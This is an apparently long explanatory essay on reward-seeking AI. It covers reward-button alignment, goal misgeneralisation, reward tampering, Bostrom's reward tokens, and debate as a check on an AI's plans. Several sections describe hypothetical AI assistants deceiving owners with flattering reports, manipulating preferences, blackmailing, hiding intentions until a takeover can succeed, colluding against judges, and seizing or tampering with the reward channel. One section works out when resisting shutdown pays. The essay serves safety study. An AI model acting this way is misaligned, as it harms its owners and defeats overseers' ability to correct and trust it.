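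Byrnes says that he and Turner are both right, since Turner disputes the claim that every AI will want the button, while Byrnes explains how to make one that does. He also distinguishes wanting button presses from wanting reward. Eating produces reward in a hungry person's brain, but the person wants food. This distinction also matters for Cohen's argument, in which an agent's interest moves along the chain from the owner to the stored number as it learns what controls its reward. An agent that wants presses can understand the wire without caring about it, because a belief about what causes reward doesn't by itself change the value function. This should give the owner little reassurance, because the button is also part of the reward channel.

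Some commenters on *Reward button alignment* doubt that the AI would keep wanting the button pressed. Human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, or to find a better one, and an AI might likewise see its desire for the button as foreign to its other goals and remove it. It might also seek the internal state that follows a press, or some mixture of ideas that happened to be active at the time, instead of the press itself. Byrnes answers that addicts want to quit because they have competing drives, which his method removes. He says an AI that keeps learning will correct the other mistakes. For example, if it comes to want red buttons in general, it will find most of them disappointing.

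This reply works for mistakes that the AI can learn from. It doesn't cover an AI that rewrites itself before the disappointment, and Byrnes assumes that security measures would prevent such rewriting. Another commenter asks what the AI would conclude if it examined its own values. The value function will have learned to rate many other things highly, such as useful knowledge or resources, because they lead to presses, and the AI might decide to keep those as goals too. Byrnes can't predict whether an AI that had gained power would insist that humans press the button or accept a robot doing it, because it is always hard to know how a learned function will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

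### How a goal can fit the training and still be wrong

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that agrees with the reward throughout training but diverges from it in a new situation. Unlike reward hacking, it can occur even when the reward function was right every time.

Suppose the assistant's owner has only ever flown for holidays planned months ahead, and always wanted the cheapest flight. The owner pressed the reward button for each of these bookings because they were happy with it. The assistant's value function now rates "cheapest flight booked" at 0.95 and "more expensive flight booked" at 0.3. Then the owner's father falls ill, and the owner asks the assistant to get them home. A flight tonight costs £900 and one on Thursday costs £120. The assistant books the Thursday flight. Its model of the world may predict that the owner will be distressed, but its value function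 learned from trips where only price mattered.

The owner doesn't press, so under the update rule from the noughts-and-crosses program, with $\alpha$ at 0.1, the value of the cheapest flight falls from 0.95 to 0.855. It takes eleven such failures to bring it below 0.3. A more capable learner would need far fewer. But even the best learner is corrected only after its first failure, and for some failures the correction comes too late or never comes. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes gives two examples, a plan to copy the AI to an outside computer and a plan to edit the reward function.

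Making the system more intelligent would not necessarily help, because the error is in what it cares about. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* uses birth control as an example. Evolution selected human ancestors for leaving descendants, and modern people understand that contraception means they will have fewer. They use it anyway, because they never wanted to leave as many descendants as possible.

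### What people show about learning from reward

Optimists see humans as evidence that simple rewards can produce good values. The brain's innate reward system makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. From something like this, together with culture, people come to value friendship and honesty and to care about strangers. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose are among those who find this comparison encouraging. According to Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%.

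Some who share this view infer that the details of the reward can't matter much. They argue that evolution had no foresight, yet it found reward circuits that work, so many others would probably work too. Pope adds that developers have far more control over an AI than parents have over a child, because they can choose everything it learns from, decide the reward for each action, test it in millions of situations, and restore an earlier copy if an experiment goes badly.

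Byrnes agrees that the innate reward function is probably simple, perhaps dozens to hundreds of lines of informal code, but he uses AlphaZero to argue that this doesn't make alignment easy. AlphaZero's reward function for chess is +1 for giving checkmate, −1 for being checkmated and 0 for a draw. From this it learns a value function that contains millions of bits of information about how good different positions are. But if the programmers swap the +1 and the −1, the same program learns to lose. Simple reward functions can thus produce complex values that differ greatly from one function to another. People who want an AI with humanlike values still have to find the right reward function, which nobody has written down.

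One of Byrnes's critics replied that reversing the sign is an extreme change, and that brains tolerate smaller ones. Human brains do differ somewhat in their innate drives, and most people still turn out tolerably decent. But nearly all people share the social drives that Byrnes thinks produce decency, so the differences among them are weak evidence about a reward function with no social drives at all. Sociopaths, who lack those drives, may be a better comparison. They grow up among everyone else and learn the same norms, but Byrnes believes that well-meaning attempts to teach them empathy have mostly taught them to fake it. If he is right, culture and good examples are not enough without a suitable reward function.

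Training data can select good values over a pretence of good values only where an honest assistant and a deceitful one would act differently. This limits a related optimistic argument, that a small amount of data should be enough to select good values if they need only a short reward function.

People's attitudes to addictive drugs support parts of both cases. Many people refuse to try heroin even though they know it would be intensely rewarding. In Byrnes's terms, the reward function would rate heroin highly, but the decision depends on the value function, which has never been updated on heroin and rates the plan of taking it as bad. Some people even alter their own rewards. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effect. These people are intelligent agents, shaped by reward, who understand their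 reward system and decline to exploit it, so Turner is right that such agents can exist.

To someone who designed the reward function, though, the same people are a failure, because they have kept goals that conflict with it and changed it to suit themselves. An AI that did this might be protecting its commitment to looking after its owner's affairs, or to finding cheap flights.

### The dispute over the "era of experience"

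In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that new agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience. The agents' rewards would come from measurable quantities in the world, such as costs, exam results or heart rates. Much of the discussion above would matter less if AI systems instead continued to learn mainly from human writing.

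Silver and Sutton recognize that an agent pursuing one such quantity won't serve every user's purposes. They propose that a neural network should choose and combine the quantities to suit the user's goal. The reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for someone who wants to get fitter, or on exam results for someone learning Spanish. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would use these reports to adjust the reward. In a podcast, Silver applied this idea to the story of an AI that covers the world with paperclips. He said that a system that received people's distress as feedback would change what it was doing as soon as the paperclips began to upset them. He did not claim to have the answers, and said that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

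Byrnes tests the proposal on Silver and Sutton's own examples. An agent could raise its fitness reward by forcing the user to exercise and preventing them from switching it off, or by taking the step counter and strapping it to a machine that shakes paint tins. It could improve the user's Spanish exam results by bribing or threatening the examiner. User feedback doesn't remove the problem, because the agent can also coerce the user into expressing satisfaction. Adjusting the mixture of measurements doesn't help either if every available mixture rewards such behavior, and Byrnes compares a reward built from 100 adjustable measurements to a "100-dimensional snake pit".

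The usual remedy is to switch the agent off, correct the reward and train again, and Byrnes thinks this will keep working for some time. It fails when an agent becomes good enough at planning to anticipate the programmers' intervention and plan around it like any other obstacle, as a person who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. Until then, researchers could produce increasingly impressive and profitable systems without learning how to give them good motives.

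Byrnes's examples assume an agent that pursues its reward or something close to it, an assumption Turner warns against. Byrnes has a reason to make it, since the agents that Silver and Sutton describe would plan and keep learning, and every reward would pull their value functions towards the reward function. That makes ruthless behaviour a real possibility, but it doesn't justify his stronger claim that, without new techniques, any kindness from such an agent would almost certainly be an act. The drug example shows that a value function can differ from the reward function in important ways and for a long time, and such a difference could in principle happen to be good for people. Byrnes accepts that this is possible but thinks it unlikely, and Silver and Sutton give no reason to count on it.

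Byrnes is less worried about today's language models. In pretraining, a model learns to produce the text that people would write, so human habits of kindness pass more or less directly into its behaviour. An agent that learns only from experience doesn't pick up those habits this way. If it watches someone queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing leads to ice cream, and will queue if it already wants some. Most people also feel a slight pull to do what they see the other person doing, which Byrnes attributes to innate social drives that nobody has yet put into a reward function.

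### Rewards modelled on social drives

Like Cohen, Byrnes doubts in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that a future agent can be given its goal in words, since programmers must write its reward function in code. He has recently been studying human social instincts to find a better reward function. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) argues that people find kindness and deference natural largely because of a drive he calls Approval Reward, which an AI may lack.

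*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes how this might work. A person with Approval Reward finds it pleasant to think that a friend or someone they admire thinks well of them, and unpleasant to think the opposite. Over time this develops into pride, a self-image and a respect for norms. A second drive, Sympathy Reward, makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. Byrnes would leave out two related drives, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and pick fights.

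Neither drive is safe to copy unchanged. An AI with only Sympathy Reward might put everybody on a heroin drip, and one with Approval Reward might brainwash people into admiring it. Human honesty may also depend partly on the fear of getting caught, which an AI that never expects to be caught would lack. Byrnes counters that people take pride in their conduct even when the audience is imaginary. Someone may want to deserve a cartoon character's respect, for example, which brainwashing can't achieve. He is unsure which consideration is stronger, and he expects human extinction anyway in the scenario he is planning for, where several groups can build brain-like AI within a year or two of one another. He thinks designing reward functions is an unsolved problem that probably has a solution.

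### What would have to go right

If Byrnes's conditions hold, the assistant comes to want button presses, and it will have a reason to take over the button as soon as it can succeed. If Turner is right about systems like the assistant, it comes to want something else. The button is then safer, but the owner still doesn't know whether the assistant wants their affairs in good order, cheap flights, or work that looks good. Showing that an AI won't want reward therefore rules out one danger, but it doesn't give a reason to expect that the AI will want what its owner intended.

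Optimists have good reasons to expect training to generalise well in systems that get most of their abilities from human text. A language model has concepts such as helpfulness before it receives any reward, so training may only need to strengthen one of them. Models that learned to follow instructions in some situations also follow them in many others. Turner counts this among the most welcome findings in the field, and he now thinks alignment is much easier than he thought in 2022. Developers can also run more tests on a model in a day than anyone could run on a person in a lifetime.

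An AI that generalises badly from its training might still be manageable. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, names some form of reward-seeking as the most notable candidate for an unintended motive, and suggests that developers could satisfy such a motive with few resources. A commenter on Byrnes's button similarly suggests that an AI which cares only about its reward for the present task may be less likely to scheme for a long-term goal.

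Most of these reasons weaken as systems learn more from their own trials and less from imitation. Tests are informative as long as the AI can't recognise them, and inherited habits help as long as later rewards don't train them away. So the optimists' case depends heavily on how developers build future AI. A developer who follows Silver and Sutton's recommendation will have to replace much of that case with an argument about a particular reward function.

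## Seizing the button or manipulating the person who presses it

Training may or may not produce an AI that wants its reward signal. Suppose it does, and the assistant runs its owner's errands only because they lead to button presses. It understands computers and people well, and it will get the presses another way if that works better. Its options depend on which parts of the reward channel it can reach.

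### Routes to a press

The assistant can mislead the owner about its work without any new access. The owner judges most jobs from the assistant's reports, so the assistant can leave out a cheaper flight it overlooked or describe a six-hour layover in Frankfurt as a chance to rest. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares an AI partly motivated by reward to a hungry dog. Hunger makes the dog more helpful when obeying the trainer seems the best way to get food, but less helpful when the trainer can't see it or it has found a spilled bag of food. Lying takes little effort, but the assistant needs new lies for every job, and the owner discovers some of them at the airport.

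Changing what the owner wants has longer-lasting effects. Carroll et al., in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), modelled people whose preferences change and an AI that can influence the change. They found that agents trained with current alignment techniques have an incentive to make people's future preferences easier to satisfy. The assistant might slowly get its owner used to package holidays, which it can book without mistakes. The owner would be sincerely pleased, so asking whether they were satisfied wouldn't expose the manipulation. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that even an AI whose rewards matched a person's true utility could change their preferences through its recommendations and gradually reduce their control over later choices.

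An assistant that coerced or drugged its owner could get the button pressed whether or not the owner liked its work. Coercion takes leverage, and an assistant that answers its owner's letters may have plenty. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that an AI with hacking skills could obtain blackmail material or money, and that an AI without robots could pay people to carry out physical tasks. It might also spend a long time earning someone's trust before manipulating them. The paper cites evaluations from 2024 in which GPT-4, now an old model, was at least as persuasive as people. But coercion is risky for an AI that others can still switch off, because people under threat know that something is wrong and may ask for help.

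The remaining routes to the reward don't involve the owner. A robot arm could press the button or, if the "button" is an approval on a screen, a program could approve jobs in the owner's name. The AI could also seize the button by controlling the room it is in and keeping people out, or break into the computer that stores the reward and change the number directly. All of these take more power than a misleading report, and people are more likely to notice them, but one success can last indefinitely, after which the quality of the AI's work has no effect on its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* illustrates this with a bear cub that learns tricks for fish. Once it is a full-grown grizzly, it can take the fish out of the trainer's hands and no longer has a reason to do the tricks.

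### Why the route is hard to predict

In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes lists several things an AI might do after gaining power. It might force people to press the button over and over, drug or brainwash them into wanting to, build a robot to press it, or build more buttons and connect them to itself. He doesn't claim to know which it would choose. The AI chooses a plan using its current value function, and reward corrects that function only after the AI acts.

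It is hard to predict whether an AI would build a robot to press the button. A robot's press closes the same circuit as a person's, so an AI that tried one would receive the reward and come to like it. But the AI has only experienced presses by human hands, and its value function may rate a robot's press as worthless. In that case it would never build the robot and never discover its mistake. An AI could also make the opposite mistake and kill everyone because it wrongly expected to enjoy a robot's presses. It could not then bring back the people who used to press the button.

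Byrnes is more confident about what this would mean for people. The AI might want humans extinct, or it might "domesticate" them into a species of enthusiastic button pressers. Either way, free people would threaten its buttons. One commenter had pictured 10<sup>40</sup> people forced to press buttons, but Byrnes thinks there is very little risk of suffering on an astronomical scale.

The uncertainty also makes defence harder. A locked server room protects the stored number but doesn't stop the AI from sending its owner flattering reports, and an owner who is hard to fool may still give in to threats.

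### Why a full reward does not make the AI passive

An AI that holds its own reward button down already receives the highest possible reward, but that reward could stop if people take the button back or cut the power, or if parts wear out. An AI that wants as much reward as possible over time has a reason to prevent all of this.

How strong that reason is depends on the AI's patience. Let the assistant receive the maximum reward of 1 at every step for as long as it runs, and let $p$ be the chance, after each step, that people shut it down for good. A reward one step later counts for $\gamma$ times as much as a reward now, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1. The expected total is

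$$V = 1 + \gamma(1-p) + \gamma^2(1-p)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

If nobody could shut the assistant down, its total reward would be $1/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose it can make one attempt to remove people's control over it, and that if the attempt fails, people shut it down immediately and it receives no more reward. The attempt raises its expected total above $V$ if its chance of success is greater than $(1-\gamma)V$.

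| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown after each step | Expected total under human control | Total if nobody could interfere | Chance of success above which the attempt pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1% | 9.9 | 10 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 9.2 | 10 | 92% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 91 | 1,000 | 9% |

The assistant in the last row already gets the maximum reward at every step, but it still gains from an attempt that has a 90% chance of failing. An impatient assistant facing the same risk of shutdown should try only if it is almost certain to succeed.

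*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. An agent that cares only about its own reward has a strong incentive to remove human control if it is patient enough or faces a significant risk of shutdown. The paper treats a gain of less than 5% as negligible. By that standard, the assistant in the first row has no real incentive to take over, since even certain success would gain it less than 1%. The paper also claims that only a "measure-zero minority" of reward functions, such as ones that reward the agent for being shut down, would remove the incentive. But that claim is about all possible reward functions, and developers don't choose theirs at random.

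The same calculation gives the assistant a reason to acquire resources. If it can reduce the risk of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% per step, its expected total rises from 91 to 500. Backup generators, spare parts, money and guards would help, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that a secure supply of electricity and parts might require control over much of human society and its infrastructure. Each further precaution brings a smaller gain, but the gain never reaches zero. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports Cohen and colleagues' view that, under their assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food. A less single-minded AI might stop much earlier, if it had other goals or ignored very small gains.

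An AI that can't yet win a conflict has good reason to wait. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that it would hide its intentions and do as people asked until it had a workable plan. Its good behaviour would therefore reveal little about what it would do later. A plan to replace it could make it act sooner. If the patient assistant learned it had a 50% chance of being shut down after each step, its expected total reward under human control would fall to about 2, and an attempt to take control with a 0.2% chance of success would be worthwhile.

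All this assumes an AI that cares about reward beyond its present task. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* distinguishes AIs that seek reward only in the current training episode, which might be a single job, from AIs that also want reward for a broader "self", such as every model that shares their weights. An on-episode assistant might lie about today's itinerary but have no reason to protect tomorrow's button presses. But the two motives are very similar, which suggests an AI could shift from one to the other.

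In a discussion of Byrnes's *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), a commenter pointed out that seeking power should appeal to an AI only if the power would be useful within its time horizon, which is currently short. Byrnes shares the worry that training meant to produce only short-term desires might accidentally produce long-term ones. The commenter accepted this, but thought it supported "this might happen" rather than "this is doomed". The commenter seems right on the argument so far.

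### A bargain for a billion dollars

Byrnes thinks people could get a great deal of work out of an AI that wants its button pressed, as long as it has no other way to get it pressed. In his example, someone gives the AI an account containing $100,000 and promises to press the button if they can later withdraw $1 billion from it. They will wait a year after the withdrawal before pressing, and use that time to check for law-breaking and other "funny business". They alone decide what counts as funny business, so the AI should ask in advance if it is unsure.

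The arrangement takes little skill in supervising AI. It is easy to see whether the money is in the account, and ordinary lawyers and accountants can make the basic checks. The year also gives the police, or angry members of the public, time to discover what the lawyers missed. For this to work, the AI must believe the promise and want nothing except the button press. It must also be unable to brainwash the person who presses the button, steal the button, kidnap the person's children or gather power by sending out copies of itself. Byrnes admits that an AI able to make a billion dollars on its own could probably do some of these things. He suggests assuming either strong precautions or a smaller task, such as building a successful app.

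The bargain fails once the AI expects more reward from stealing the button than from honest work. Suppose honest work gives it a 60% chance of one press, and controlling the button would give it 1,000 presses. A theft attempt with a 1% chance of success then yields ten presses on average, while honest work yields 0.6. The prospect of further bargains would help deter theft, because a failed attempt would forfeit them. But the skills that make the AI more useful, such as planning, negotiation and programming, also make it better at theft.

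The year's delay also makes the AI more dangerous. To work today for a button press more than a year away, an AI must care a good deal about distant rewards, and such an AI has the most to gain from taking control. An AI that cared only about the current hour would be safer, but a reward that far away wouldn't motivate it to work.

Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, examines such deals more generally. He is most optimistic about deals with AIs too weak to seize power, since a dominant AI could probably get whatever people offered by taking over. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* likewise observes that agreements between people tend to hold when neither side is sure it would win a conflict. Even a weaker AI must trust the offer for a deal to work. Carlsmith notes that developers control nearly everything an AI sees and often feed it false information, including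 fake chances to misbehave, so the AI may well mistake a genuine offer for another test. He recommends that developers never deceive AIs in situations where they need to be believed. They could also put their promises in official public records, which are hard to fake, or have the people making the promises take lie-detector tests.

Carlsmith thinks it may be impossible to offer enough to an AI with long-term goals that no amount of resources would satisfy. He is more hopeful about AIs whose desires are short-term or easy to satisfy. If an AI has become fixated on part of the reward process, developers could offer it control over that part in return for good behavior. For example, a person might let the assistant hold its own button for an hour after each honest report.

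If developers can easily satisfy an AI, so can others. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns that other AIs, or people trying to take power, could easily win such an AI over. They might not even need access to its reward channel. Redwood Research's *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (2026) considers a rival country that promises to reward the AI later if it helps disempower its developers now, and a future AI that has taken over and rewards those who helped it. The paper considers reward-seeking AIs worryingly likely to respond to such promises, and finds the available countermeasures somewhat unreliable. If so, developers can lose control of the AI even while they have perfect control of the button, because the AI expects someone else to press it in the future.

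### Bostrom's reward tokens

*Reward button alignment* quotes two ideas from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In one, the AI's final goal is for a red button in a bunker never to be pressed. The button need not be connected to anything, and could even be made of modelling clay. The AI only has to believe that serving its principal, the person it works for, is more likely to keep the button unpressed than rebelling.

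The other idea is to build an AI that wants to receive particular secret numbers, which Bostrom calls cryptographic reward tokens. The designers generate the numbers before they create the AI. They store them where somebody can destroy them quickly if the AI tries to seize them, and release them at a steady rate while it cooperates. Writing a large number into its own memory would not satisfy this AI, since it wants those specific numbers and cannot work them out.

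Bostrom also makes the AI very impatient by limiting how much it can gain from later tokens. The first token gives it 99% of its maximum possible utility, the next gives it 99% of what remains, and so on. He supposes that the AI sees at least a 2% risk of losing the next token if it rebels, and less than a 1% risk if it cooperates.

To check that cooperation wins, count the utility still available as 1, and assume that an AI which loses the next token loses all the later ones as well. If it cooperates, it has a chance of at least 0.99 of getting a token worth 0.99, so it expects at least

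$$0.99 \times 0.99 = 0.9801$$

If the AI rebels, it has at most a 0.98 chance of getting the token. Even if a successful rebellion also brought every later token, for a total reward of 1, the AI's expected reward would be at most 0.98. Cooperating has a higher expected reward, though perhaps by only 0.0001.

The result depends on how much the AI trusts the people who hold the tokens. Bostrom points out that the AI might reasonably worry that they will change their minds, demand more, fail to notice that it has done its part, or fall ill. If these worries amount to a 3% risk of not being rewarded, cooperation is worth at most 0.97, even if all the later tokens are certain to follow the first. Rebellion with a 2% risk of failure is worth at least 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.9702, even if no later tokens follow, so the AI rebels.

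More generally, if $c$ is the risk of losing the token through cooperation and $r$ the risk of losing it through rebellion, cooperation is certain to be better when

$$r > 0.01 + 0.99c$$

With $c$ at 3%, a risk of failure above 3.97% is enough to deter the AI from rebelling, and guards could easily create that much risk. The patient assistant in the earlier table, which faced a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, would be deterred only by a 91% chance of failure. The tokens therefore work mostly because the AI is indifferent to the distant future, and the vault contributes rather little.

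Developers don't know how to give an AI desires this precise. Byrnes notes that researchers now rarely talk of "giving" an AI a utility function, and that some of Bostrom's details depend on being able to do so. He thinks training could still make an AI want the tokens, much as it could make one want button presses. But training might not reproduce the 99% rule, and any other desires the AI had would be a further problem. After two tokens, only 0.01% of the utility from tokens is left, so even a weak desire for something else could outweigh all the remaining tokens.

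The tokens protect the last links of the reward channel much better than the earlier ones. Somebody must still decide whether the AI has earned the next token, and the AI can deceive or threaten that person. Byrnes suggests giving keys to several people and requiring a minimum number of them to agree before they release a token, so that the AI would have to influence several people at once. He considers even this only marginally better than a button on a wall. Bostrom adds that an AI unable to rule out that it lives in a computer simulation might weigh its options quite differently. His more practical worry is that the token scheme assumes people can tell whether the AI's work is in their interest.

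### Whether judging work is easier than doing it

In his 2024 exchange with Yudkowsky, Barnett expected supervisors to stay in control and judge an AI's work accurately nearly all the time, because evaluating work tends to be easier than producing it. He added that people can use AI tools that aren't agents to help them evaluate and monitor the system, and so provide accurate rewards without getting hacked.

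Everyday experience supports him. A reviewer spends far less time on a paper than its author did, and investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people generalise from the wrong cases. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in the class NP are much harder to solve than to check, but NP by definition contains only problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. Wentworth's counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. Writing one is easy, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it stops.

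A commenter offered a simpler example. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but someone who sees only the product will find it very hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the person who made the number also reveals the two primes, anyone can check it. Several of Wentworth's critics make versions of this point, arguing that a supervisor can reject any work that arrives without a proof they can follow. One critic imagines asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and getting one of 6.000001 inches. The customer can ask for a taller pile instead of buying a better ruler.

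Wentworth replies that sending work back doesn't help against an adversary that searches for whatever will fool the judge, since a fooled judge sees no reason to send it back. He adds that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. If missing one meant a death sentence, he argues, almost nobody would feel competent to review papers. His critic answers that nobody would dare to write papers under that rule either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a "meaningful probability" of catching fraud.

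The critic's answer works for frauds that an AI must repeat and for an AI with a lot to lose if caught, but it works badly for a single irreversible act. The patient assistant in the last row of the table would attempt a takeover even if people would stop it nine times in ten.

Recent results on AI judges support both sides. In the experiments by Plesner and colleagues, a cheap grader was nearly as useful as the best one, but a model graded by a copy of itself got worse. Frontier models could grade all the tasks, so the experiments don't test work that is beyond every available judge. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) studies a language model with a verifier that can tell whether an unfinished text could still be completed in a way that meets the requirements. It proves that, even in very simple settings, such a verifier can make an intractable task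 tractable. A good judge is therefore very valuable, but the result assumes that the verifier is correct and doesn't show how to build one for work that people don't understand.

Barnett's non-agentic tools would not want the button, so they would have no motive to help the AI cheat, but they would still have to be good enough. Amodei and colleagues considered a reward function that is itself an agent and searches for situations that the AI rates highly but a person would not. They noted that this checker would have to be more powerful, in a somewhat subtle sense, than the AI it checks. If the most capable systems are all agents, developers may have to choose between tools they can trust and tools that are strong enough.

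### Plans that convince without being right

The hardest case for Barnett is work whose success nobody can observe until it is too late. Byrnes considers asking the AI that wants presses for a better plan for aligning AI, and promising a press if people are happy with the result. People could check a bank account for the billion dollars, but they have no such test for an alignment plan, so the AI gets its press for a plan that convinces them, whether or not the plan would work. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagree strongly about what makes a good plan, which Byrnes takes as a sign of how hard it is for a third party to tell who is right. If their views really are incompatible, at least one of these two leading experts has found bad arguments convincing for years.

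Wentworth makes a similar case in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), which doesn't depend on the AI having goals. He expects early AI systems to produce "slop", which looks fine at first glance but doesn't solve the problem. Researchers can't safely test a plan for aligning a superintelligence by building one, so they might ask the AI to criticise its own plan or prove that it will work. Wentworth expects the resulting arguments to sound good to the researchers but contain subtle, fatal gaps, because such arguments are much easier to find than a real solution. The danger would be greater with an AI that was trying to get the button pressed, because it would have a reason to look for those arguments.

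One proposal is to pay the AI for the outcome, so that people don't have to judge the plan. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has discussed paying a risk-averse AI $500 for a plan, with a bonus if humanity survives. People would pay it on the same terms if it said it knew of no adequate plan, so that it would say so when it thought honesty would improve the odds of survival. A critic objected that such an AI would care only slightly about whether the plan worked, so even a tiny threat to the $500, such as a charge for computing time, could stop it from thinking hard about the problem.

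Debate between AIs is another possible remedy. In Byrnes's version, developers run two copies of the AI. One writes a plan, the other explains why the plan is bad, and the judge presses the button for whichever copy is more convincing. Debate is useful because checking a flaw that someone has pointed out can be much easier than finding it. For example, it is extremely difficult to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but quite easy to confirm a correct claim about where the hole is. Wentworth's critic made this point and asked for an example of a hole that people would struggle to confirm even after somebody had pointed it out.

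Wentworth answered that people would rarely notice such examples even if they were common, and suggested looking for them in a contest for deliberately obscure code. He also cited juries, which are notoriously unreliable even though they hear lawyers from both sides. The critic replied with a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. In the entries the critic had looked at, people without special training could quickly recognise the tricks once somebody pointed them out. Another commenter replied that juries may go wrong because courts explain the rules badly or because jurors ignore them. This is a fair reply, so juries are weak evidence for either side.

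A more basic difficulty arises when the critic finds nothing. Fixing every flaw an AI reports doesn't establish that none remain, and at some point people have to believe an AI that says the plan is sound. One commenter suggested that the dispute contains two separate claims, both probably true. The first is that making something work in every case is harder than making it work in one, and the second is that confirming a particular flaw is easier than finding it. Debate takes advantage of the second but doesn't remove the difficulty described by the first, so it can show people that a plan is bad much more reliably than it can show them that a plan is good.

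Byrnes finds debate more interesting in this setting than he used to, but he still expects it to fail. Both debaters want their buttons pressed, as does the judge if it is a similar AI, so they would all gain by subverting the arrangement together. He thinks that would be easier for them than solving alignment and explaining the solution to a human. They might only need to persuade someone to connect them to the internet.

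The contest increases the debaters' incentive to seize the button. If each debater wins half the time, it expects half a press per round, while a joint takeover would give both of them a press every round. Even if they would lose all future presses by failing, each can expect to gain from a takeover that is more likely than not to succeed. Rewarding the loser as well would make conspiracy less attractive, but it would also give the loser less reason to argue.

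Carlsmith proposes paying an AI that reports collusion if the report leads to evidence people can check for themselves. That would give each debater a reason to betray the other. The payment would have to be worth more to the informer than its share of a successful takeover, and the informer would have to believe that people would pay it.

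## Changing the objective so that tampering does not pay

Guards, multiple keyholders and rival debaters make tampering harder, but they don't remove the AI's incentive to tamper. Other proposals change the AI's objective so that it would gain nothing by seizing the button, even if nobody were watching. Most of this work is mathematical and starts with an idealized agent that has a strong incentive to tamper.

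### An ideal reward maximiser and the delusion box

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, chooses its action at step $k$ by the rule

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The rule is easiest to read from right to left. Each $q$ is a program that could be running the world. Run on a universal computer $U$, it takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations, $o$, and rewards, $r$. The last sum covers every program that would have produced the agent's experience so far, followed by one particular future. A program of $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so simpler worlds count for more. The bracket adds up the rewards from the present step to the last one, $m$. The remaining sums average over what AIXI might observe and receive at each step, and each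 "max" represents its choice of the best action at a later step. The "arg max" gives the action that leads to the highest total.

AIXI tries to raise only the sum of the $r$'s, however the rewards come about.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau gave agents of this kind a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent replace its sensor readings with anything it chooses. They compared four agents with different objectives.

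| What the agent wants | Does it use the box? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| High reward | Yes | The box can supply the maximum reward at every step |
| To reach a goal defined by what it observes | Yes | The box can display the goal |
| To predict its next observation | Yes | A fixed picture is easy to predict |
| To learn about its surroundings | No | It already knows what the box will show |

The second agent receives no reward and still cheats, so removing the reward signal is not enough if the goal depends on what the agent observes. The fourth agent has no reason to use the box, but its goal doesn't account for anyone's interests either. For example, it might cancel its owner's flight to find out what happens.

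### Three places to tamper

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021, revised from a 2019 paper) uses causal diagrams to work out which parts of the reward channel an agent has a reason to interfere with. An arrow in these diagrams means that one thing may affect another. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to a reward. For the AI assistant, one such path runs through the owner's journeys, and another runs through the program that calculates the reward. The designers want to keep the first path and cut the second. Since the arrows show only possible effects, a diagram can prove that an agent has no motive to influence something, but it can't prove that the agent has one.

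An agent can tamper with the reward function itself. One version of a Super Mario game has a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves in the game, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. An agent can also tamper with the feedback that trains the reward function, for instance by faking an update from its manufacturer. Or it can falsify the reward function's inputs. A self-driving car, for example, could exploit a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have reached its destination.

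The 2019 version gives a small example of tampering with feedback. An agent must learn whether its user wants rocks or diamonds, and an expert has just told it, correctly, that the answer is diamonds. With each of its two remaining moves, the agent can search for a diamond, which succeeds a quarter of the time, collect a rock, which always succeeds, or ask a fool who always says "rock". The reward program uses the most recent answer. Two searches bring an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Asking the fool and then collecting a rock brings a guaranteed reward of 1, so an ordinary reward maximiser asks the fool.

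### Judging plans by the present reward function

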